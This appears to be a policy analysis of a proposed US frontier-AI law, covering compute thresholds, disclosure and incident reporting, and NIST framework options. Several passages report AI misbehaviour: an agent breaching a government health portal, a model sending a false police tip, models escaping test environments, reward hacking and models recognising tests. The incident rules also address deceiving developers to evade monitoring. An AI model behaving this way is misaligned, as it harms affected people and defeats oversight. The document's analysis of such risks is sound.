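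The bill's wording supports either answer. The counting rule includes the original run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it does not require the same company to have trained the earlier model. On that reading, the firm has trained a model with just over 2 × 10^26 operations and must file the same model and incident reports as the research lab above. But a frontier developer must have trained a model "using" more compute than the threshold, and this firm used only 1/200,000 as much as the original developer, which suggests the law does not cover it.

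The narrower reading makes more sense, since the firm can't tell the public much about how someone else trained the model. But a small company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would want more certainty than that reading provides. The bill's definition of "substantial modification" doesn't help, because it covers changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, and doesn't specify how much retraining would count.

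Congress may want to cover some of these firms because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the original developer may be abroad, out of reach of American regulators. It could count the original compute only when the modifier adds a substantial share, such as a third of that amount. That would exempt the contracts firm, but it would also exempt someone who removed safeguards, which takes very little compute. A separate rule against deliberately removing safeguards would address that problem better than a lower compute threshold.

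### Why compute is a weak proxy for danger

Drafters can no longer assume that the most capable models are also the ones with the most training compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some were well below that figure and that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute.

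This matters even if Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold and therefore counts as a frontier developer, because the bill's model reports and incident reports cover only frontier models. Anthropic could have to report on one Claude model but not on another that was just as capable. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, fell outside regulation that relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

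Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed 10^26, because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Hendrix's June list of five covered companies depended on each having trained such a model. A law that uses a compute threshold should require developers to report their totals to the government, including for models somewhat below the threshold, so that officials can check whether any covered developer is missing.

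Better algorithms are the main reason that compute becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. Models just below a fixed legal threshold would become steadily more capable. McCandlish expects this to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms.

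Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, widens the gap further. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and distill it into a smaller public model using only 2 × 10^25 operations. The bill would cover the large model but probably not the one the public used.

Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computing a model uses at run time. A developer can often get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on the same problem. A model given 100 times as much computing per question might handle much harder tasks, but its training total would not change.

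Compute is still a useful measure because companies know how much they will use before they start training, and McCandlish agrees that it remains essential to AI development. He argues that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. When Anthropic backed California's SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

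The cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three days. A threshold at that level would cover many smaller developers if it applied to everyone, so it makes sense to limit it to companies with large budgets. The threshold would also work only temporarily. If compute needs halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would need fewer than 10^25 in 2030.

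### Thresholds that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was justified. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

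There are good reasons to allow increases in the thresholds. Inflation pushes revenue and spending up, and cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^26 operations, some with models that may pose little risk. Companies also worry that an agency with full discretion over the thresholds could extend the law to start-ups that Congress never meant to regulate.

But the bill directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An official who followed these criteria and concluded that the threshold should be 5 × 10^25 would need Congress to make the change.

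Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would fix this. To reassure small companies, Congress could set a minimum threshold of 10^25, or allow a lower one only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

### Perplexity as a capability trigger

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a law could measure capability directly. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure and published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

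Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Pretraining loss is the loss of a model that has been through only the first stage of training.

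Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

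These are proposals for agreement among companies, but a statute could use the same measure, for example by covering any model whose loss on a standard set of texts fell below a fixed number. That would capture gains from better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity, which is calculated from loss, "directionally much better than just compute", while doubting that it was exactly the right metric.

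Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

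Kaplan compared loss with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability that Anthropic calculates internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for OpenAI's models that show the problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
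| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would apply to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, whose capability score was 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, although their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan also warned that developers could get around a loss limit by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what its developer wanted. He noted that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that discouraging pretraining would make models less safe, because it covers only four models, which may differ in other ways. Kaplan also cautioned that models have become better at recognising when they are being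 tested.

Kaplan's objection is strongest against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed combining it with other evaluations. His own list includes benchmarks that developers run after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

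A finished model's benchmark score would be a better basis for deciding whether the law covers it than its pretraining loss, but it also has problems. A model that is excellent at law but no help with weapons can still get a high general score. Benchmarks also become too easy, so an agency would have to keep replacing them and resetting the threshold. And a company wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had built the model.

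That delay matters because developers use new models before the public sees them. Anthropic's published data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the November model scored well above the company's best public one. A law with a capability trigger would therefore need to require testing before internal use, not just before release.

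### Capability thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

Whether the FRONTIER Act covers a developer does not depend on any test result. The Act addresses capability only through the thresholds that large developers write into their own safety frameworks. Each framework must explain how the developer tests its models against those thresholds and uses the results to decide on release and internal use.

Companies could therefore treat identical models differently. Suppose tests show that a model raises the share of novices who can complete a hazardous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. A company whose framework classifies a model as dangerous once 20% of novices can complete the task would have to treat it as dangerous, while a company with a 50% threshold would not, and both could be complying with their frameworks. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might narrow the range of thresholds, and a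 licensed assessor would also judge whether the very large developers' frameworks were adequate.

Developers in the lowest tier would not need capability thresholds. The research lab with $4 billion in spending would have to publish a report when it released a model, including any catastrophic-risk assessments it had carried out under its framework. But the bill doesn't require the lab to have a framework, so that part of the report could be empty.

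Trahan's November outline includes duties on recursive self-improvement, which would bring one specific capability into the law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the full text was not yet available, so it is unclear whether those duties would apply to models below the compute threshold.

A better rule would probably use compute and spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what further duties apply. For example, the law could require any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development to test its most capable models, regardless of how much compute it used to train them. This would cover both the efficient developer and the research lab. A smaller developer could still produce a dangerous model, so the law could also let an official designate an individual model based on published evidence that it has a listed capability. Given how the government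 restricted particular models in 2026, that power should come with notice, a deadline for a decision and a right to appeal to a court.

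## Writing the disclosure and incident-reporting duties

The law must also specify what covered developers publish, what they report privately to the government, and how quickly. Section 4 of the July text of the FRONTIER Act is the natural draft to work from, and most of its structure comes from state law.

California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of that law. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

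### The safety framework

A large frontier developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering all its frontier models within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements are due halfway through that year, so existing companies would have about six months to adapt to them if the rules arrived on time.

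The framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results in deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and uses internal controls to make staff follow the framework.

The federal bill's list seems to be missing an item that requires developers to describe their safeguards. It refers twice to "such mitigation", but the closest it comes to such a requirement is a general reference to widely accepted methods of risk mitigation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they apply mitigations in light of their test results. A court would probably expect some account of safeguards under the federal bill anyway, because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and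 mitigate risk, but copying the California wording would be simpler.

The clause on changes has a similar gap. Under the June draft, a developer had to publish any material modification within 30 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July text requires it to publish only a justification within 30 days. The clause on annual reviews requires it to publish the updated framework but sets no deadline. Suppose a company drops a safeguard on 1 March, posts its justification on 30 March, and posts the new framework in December. For nine months, the public would be reading a framework that the company no longer followed. The general duty to comply with the published framework might rule this out, but Congress could settle the point by requiring developers to publish a change before they act on it.

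### Reports on released models and on internal use

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It would also describe each catastrophic-risk assessment done under the framework, the results, how far outsiders took part, and any other safety steps the developer took. The report would have to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for researchers to compare models.

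A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it. It can also delay the public report when it supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report at that point.

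Under the bill, a large developer would send the government a confidential summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. It would do so every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts. California's SB 53 imposes nearly the same duty, but a developer can set a different reasonable schedule simply by notifying the state.

The bill does not list what the summary must contain, so a developer could submit two sentences saying the risk was low. The duty also applies only to the large tier. A lab in the lowest tier that never released its model would have to file neither a transparency report nor a summary, and the government would hear about the model only if something went wrong. Congress could require the summary from every frontier developer and list its contents, such as the work the model does, the company systems it can reach,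 and any attempt it made that quarter to get around a restriction.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The last requirement improves on SB 53, which requires developers to keep the original but does not require them to send it to the state.

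The federal bill also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California lacks. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed description of a filter can help people evade it. But safety frameworks exist mostly to describe these mechanisms, so a broad reading would let a company black out the parts that outsiders most need. A narrower version would allow redaction only where publication would make a safeguard materially easier to defeat.

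The ban on false statements is narrow. It prohibits a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in a transparency report, but it does not mention the framework, the quarterly summary or incident reports. Existing criminal law already covers knowing and wilful lies to federal agencies, including those in the confidential documents. A false claim in a published framework is a harder case because the company makes it to the public, not to an agency.

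SB 53 goes further by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Incident reports

The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights;
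- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm. A report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary requires by regulation.

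If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in that clause, so a company could argue that it never has to tell the Under Secretary about the most urgent incidents. That is surely not the intention, and adding the words "in addition" would fix it.

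The table below compares these duties with state law. The New York and Illinois columns rely on the Future of Privacy Forum's June comparison, and a dash marks a point that the comparison does not cover.

| Duty | FRONTIER Act (July) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow it | Same | Similar | Similar |
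| Report with each new model | All frontier developers | Same | Similar | Similar |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | – | – |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to law enforcement | 24 hours | – | – |
| Weight theft or loss of control without harm | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
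| Model deceiving its developer | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Redactions | With reasons; full copy to the government | With reasons; developer keeps the original | – | – |
| False statements | Banned in model reports | Banned more broadly | – | – |
| Filing on ownership | Yearly, large developers | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Retaliation ban, notice of rights, anonymous channel | – | Retaliation ban, notice of rights, anonymous channel |

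On paper, the federal incident rule is stronger than any state rule. It matches the shortest state deadline and covers thefts and losses of control that injure nobody. California requires a report of the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Reports there go to the Office of Emergency Services, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes.

### What happened to the whistleblower protections

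According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations and gave remedies to those who suffered retaliation. These protections were weaker than those in California and Illinois, where companies must also tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The July bill dropped the June draft's protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

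Employees do have one channel, since any member of the public may confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the Under Secretary must review reports from developers and may choose whether to review those from the public. The channel also covers only incidents. An engineer who knew that the company had skipped tests promised in its framework could not use it until an incident occurred, and would have no protection from dismissal after reporting.

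The omission matters because much of section 4 depends on facts that only insiders know. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists, but often only an employee can tell whether anyone follows it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 and Obernolte sponsored in the House, would protect AI workers from retaliation. Congress could add its terms to section 4 or pass it alongside. If it stays a separate bill, though, the frontier duties might pass without it.

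### Two incidents from 2026

Two recent cases show how much the incident definition leaves to interpretation. In June an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

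The duty applies only to incidents involving frontier models. Haiku is Anthropic's small model line, and if Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would not have to report an incident, whatever the model had done. The same would be true of the OpenAI agent if it ran on a model below that threshold.

Even if both models exceeded the threshold, the first trigger would not cover the Medicare case, because it applies to unauthorized access to model weights and the agent accessed someone else's records. The second trigger requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The bill's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and minor effects fall far short of that. The deception trigger would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself.

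That leaves "loss of control", which the bill does not define. An agent that breaks into a government portal without authorisation is out of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that it never lost control of the model because its staff could have stopped the agent at any time. Elsewhere, the bill lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a type of catastrophic conduct, which suggests that "loss of control" means something closer to escape. I think the better reading covers the breach, since a developer that doesn't know what its agent is doing can hardly claim to control it, but a company's lawyers would have a reasonable argument that it need not report the breach.

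The police tip probably falls outside the definition. The fourth trigger covers only deception of "its frontier developer", and the model deceived the police. Filling in a public web form also looks more like a mistake by a model with internet access than a loss of control, and the incident did not show materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even where the definition applies, the 72-hour deadline might not help much, because it runs from when the developer learns the facts. Part of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic had noticed anything, and the bill gives a company no reason to look harder.

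A report would not have reached the people affected either. It would go to any state attorney general who had opted in and to the Under Secretary, who must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know. Section 4 does not require the developer to tell the owner of the system that its model broke into. Under the July bill, OpenAI could have reported the breach to the Under Secretary in June and still not told the Australian government until September.

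### What the November revision would change

Trahan's November outline would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about. The effect depends on the wording, and she had not released the full text by the end of November.

The near-miss provision would probably cover the Medicare case. An autonomous breach of a government health system is a smaller version of the cyberattacks the bill lists, and a sensible definition of a near miss would include it. The false tip is less likely to qualify, because it was never close to killing 50 people. If "near miss" means close to a catastrophe, the law would not cover most agent misbehaviour.

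The should-have-known standard deals with late discovery. If a company's logs recorded the false tip in July and nobody read them until September, the reporting clock could start in July. This would help only with events that count as incidents, and it would need a standard of care. The Under Secretary could specify, for example, that a developer should know within seven days what its agents did on outside websites.

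Neither change would affect models below the compute threshold unless the revision also extended the duty to cover them. The revision could, for example, apply incident reporting to every model a covered developer makes.

A broad definition of an incident can produce too many reports. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 takes an unauthorised action on somebody else's system, that one company would have ten incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. Urgent reports on all of them would make the serious ones hard to spot.

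A drafter could separate the events by severity. If a model broke into an outside system, copied itself or disabled monitoring, its developer would have 72 hours to report the event and notify the owner of any affected system. Developers would list lesser events in the quarterly summary. American aviation offers a precedent for handling the lesser events. Pilots report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and in return the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations.

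California's expert group recommended on 18 November that the state expand its own incident reporting, after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new AI caucus in the House wants to assess the causes of incidents and inform Congress's response. The anonymised annual report in the July bill would give the caucus little information for that work.

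### Evidence on whether disclosure works

Research so far measures how much companies disclose and how good their plans look. It doesn't measure whether disclosure prevents accidents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored developers out of 100 on how much they revealed about matters such as training data, compute and how their models are used. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, so the fall overstates how much any one company changed. The index is still a useful baseline from before SB 53 took effect, and it suggests that voluntary openness doesn't reliably improve over time.

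Safety frameworks do worse when judged on content. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the frameworks lacked quantitative limits on acceptable risk. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Requiring every developer to match the best practice on every criterion would therefore help, but it would leave gaps that no company had filled. The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a low score does not prove that a company is careless.

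A third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025), used only public evidence to score 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023. The average score was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it, which is a reason to have developers report sensitive safeguards to the government, as the FRONTIER Act does with unredacted copies.

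There is little evidence on compliance with SB 53 itself beyond xAI's cursory framework and a disputed case involving OpenAI. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when that capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in any duty to follow one's own plan. The developer writes the standard, so it benefits from unclear drafting. Federal minimum requirements could reduce this problem by making developers specify thresholds and safeguards precisely enough for an auditor to check.

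*California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, is more critical of SB 53. It scored the law against ten governance principles on a four-level scale and found only partial or vague alignment. The analysis assessed the law's text within days of it taking effect, so it can't show how developers responded.

### The First Amendment objection

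The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so developers could challenge parts of section 4. Preemption would not remove this objection, because the amendment binds Congress as well as the states. The Trump administration has already raised it in a December 2025 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information.

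Courts review some compelled disclosures leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Other laws that compel particular content usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The government often loses under that test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

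Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 create the most difficulty for a frontier law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. It did so even though companies had to give those assessments to the state only on request, so confidential reporting does not by itself avoid the problem.

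California's AI laws have had mixed results in court. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a law that regulated people's use of AI to make deceptive election material, including its labelling rule for parody. AB 2013 is closer to the FRONTIER Act because it regulates developers, requiring those of any size to post high-level summaries of their training data (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

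Against that background, most of section 4 looks defensible. Release dates, supported languages and the fact that model weights were stolen are ordinary product and safety information, much like what makers of cars and medical devices already report. The framework is more open to legal challenge, because in it a company must state its own view of how dangerous its products could become. A challenger would compare that with the assessments at issue in *NetChoice*.

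The government would have good answers. The bill concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the California laws concerned the ideas that users see. Few government interests are more compelling than preventing mass death, and the duty falls on a few companies that mostly publish such documents already. The redaction clause also weakens any complaint about trade secrets.

Careful drafting can lower the risk further. Congress could require developers to disclose the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they used, but not their opinions about AI's effects on society. It could include findings in the bill that tie each duty to a specific danger. It could also add a severability clause, so that incident reporting would stay in force if a court struck down the framework duty.

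## Giving legal weight to NIST's risk management framework

A law that requires developers to write safety frameworks needs a standard for what an adequate framework contains. Congress could write that standard itself, direct an agency to write it, or adopt an existing one. The obvious candidate is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (RMF), which is voluntary and so has legal force only where a statute, regulation or contract gives it some.

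### What the RMF contains

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) about two years later. It is meant for organisations of every size and sector, whether they train models or buy software that uses them. Its core is a list of 72 outcomes under four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | Outcomes | Example of an outcome |
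|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk |
| Map | Works out what a system is for and whom it could harm | 18 | The organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and documents it |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 | The organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks |
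| Manage | Acts on the results and responds to incidents | 13 | The organisation decides whether development or release should proceed |

Users of the framework can choose the outcomes that suit them and work through them in almost any order. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist.

NIST also writes profiles, which apply the RMF to a particular setting or technology. Its profile for generative AI, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks, including help with weapons, confident but false answers, and harmful bias. The profile suggests more than 200 actions to manage them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

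The profile covers only risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024 and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it cites research finding that language models gave little help beyond what an ordinary web search provides. That judgement soon became outdated. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

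In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the RMF, according to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page. A revision was in progress in summer 2026, and version 1.0 still appears to be current. The edits could affect several outcomes, since one of the six categories under Govern concerns workforce diversity and one outcome under Measure concerns environmental impact. NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, according to an April 2026 announcement on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

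### From a risk to a decision

The first risk in the generative AI profile is that a model makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Take the earlier example of a model that raises the share of novices who can complete a hazardous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. Its developer could work through the RMF as follows:

1. Under Map 1.5, it decides how much risk it will tolerate and documents the answer. Suppose it chooses a success rate of no more than 30%.
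2. Under Measure 2.6, it checks whether the remaining risk exceeds that tolerance. At 25%, it doesn't.
3. Under Manage 1.1, it decides whether to go ahead, and releases the model.
4. Under Manage 1.4, it documents the remaining risk for its customers and users.

The developer has done everything these four outcomes call for. If it had chosen a tolerance of 20%, the same test result would have led it to add safeguards or hold the model back. The RMF gives no reason to prefer either number, because it "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

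NIST is firmer where "catastrophic risks are present", and advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risks. But the RMF doesn't define a catastrophic risk, so the developer would decide whether the advice applied.

### Five ways to use the RMF in a statute

A statute could give the RMF anywhere from almost no legal force to a great deal. In each case below, it helps to ask what would happen to the developer that released its model at 25%.

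**A bare reference** is the lightest option:

> A large frontier developer shall consider the NIST AI Risk Management Framework when it writes its frontier AI framework.

Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure similarly requires operators to consider the RMF, or a comparable framework, in their risk policies. Such a clause shows newcomers where to start, but a company can comply, as the developer in the example did, by reading the document and keeping a note that it has done so.

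**A duty to explain departures** makes a company's choices visible:

> A large frontier developer shall publish a list of the outcomes in version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework that it does not pursue, with its reasons for each.

A 1996 federal law similarly requires agencies to use privately developed consensus standards where practical, or explain to the White House budget office why they have not. The lists would let outsiders compare AI developers, although developers could answer many of the 72 outcomes with boilerplate. The developer in the example would not have to explain its 30% tolerance, because that tolerance does not depart from the RMF.

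**Evidence of reasonable care** matters when somebody sues:

> In a civil action for harm from a frontier model, a court may treat conformity with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as evidence of reasonable care, and failure to conform as evidence of its absence.

Courts can often hear this kind of evidence already. Mondaq's law-firm commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says another voluntary NIST profile, on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. A statute would mainly settle how much the evidence counts. In the example, a jury would hear that the developer followed the process and accepted a 25% success rate, and could still find the developer negligent.

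**A safe harbour or affirmative defence** protects a company that follows the RMF:

> A developer is not liable for a civil penalty under this section if it proves that it discovered the violation through its own testing or review, corrected it within 30 days, and was in substantial compliance with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

This wording creates an affirmative defence, which the company has to prove. Under a full safe harbour, any company that followed the RMF would count as complying with the law, so the developer in the example would be protected from liability under it even if someone used its model to cause a disaster.

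Texas has a narrow defence of this kind. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, or by following state agency guidelines. Only the internal review option requires substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act mostly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so a careful company may seldom need the defence.

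Colorado's 2024 AI Act relied on the RMF more heavily. Companies that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, had to run a risk management programme, and the RMF was one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. The act also gave a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the RMF or a comparable framework.

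Those duties never took effect, and the narrower law that replaced the act in May 2026 seems to have dropped both the risk programme and the defence that went with it. The Texas law is less than a year old, so there is hardly any experience of how such defences work in practice.

A broad safe harbour could also make companies less careful. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $200 million in damages, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the annual chance of one from 5% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability from $10 million to $2 million a year, so it would pay for itself. If RMF paperwork removes the liability altogether, the developer saves $5 million a year by leaving the safeguard out. Even the weaker evidence rule could have this effect. If it halved the developer's chance of losing in court, the safeguard would reduce expected liability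 by only $4 million a year, less than it costs.

Supporters of safe harbours can reply that many companies would do no risk management without a reward. This argument is good for ordinary businesses but weaker for frontier developers, which already have safety teams. Limiting the defence to violations that a company finds and fixes itself, as Colorado did, keeps more of the incentive to comply.

**A binding requirement** goes furthest:

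> A large frontier developer shall achieve each outcome in the Measure and Manage functions of version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST documents have become binding before. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. But this clause wouldn't stop the developer in the example, because the RMF lets it choose its own risk tolerance.

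### Problems with borrowing the RMF

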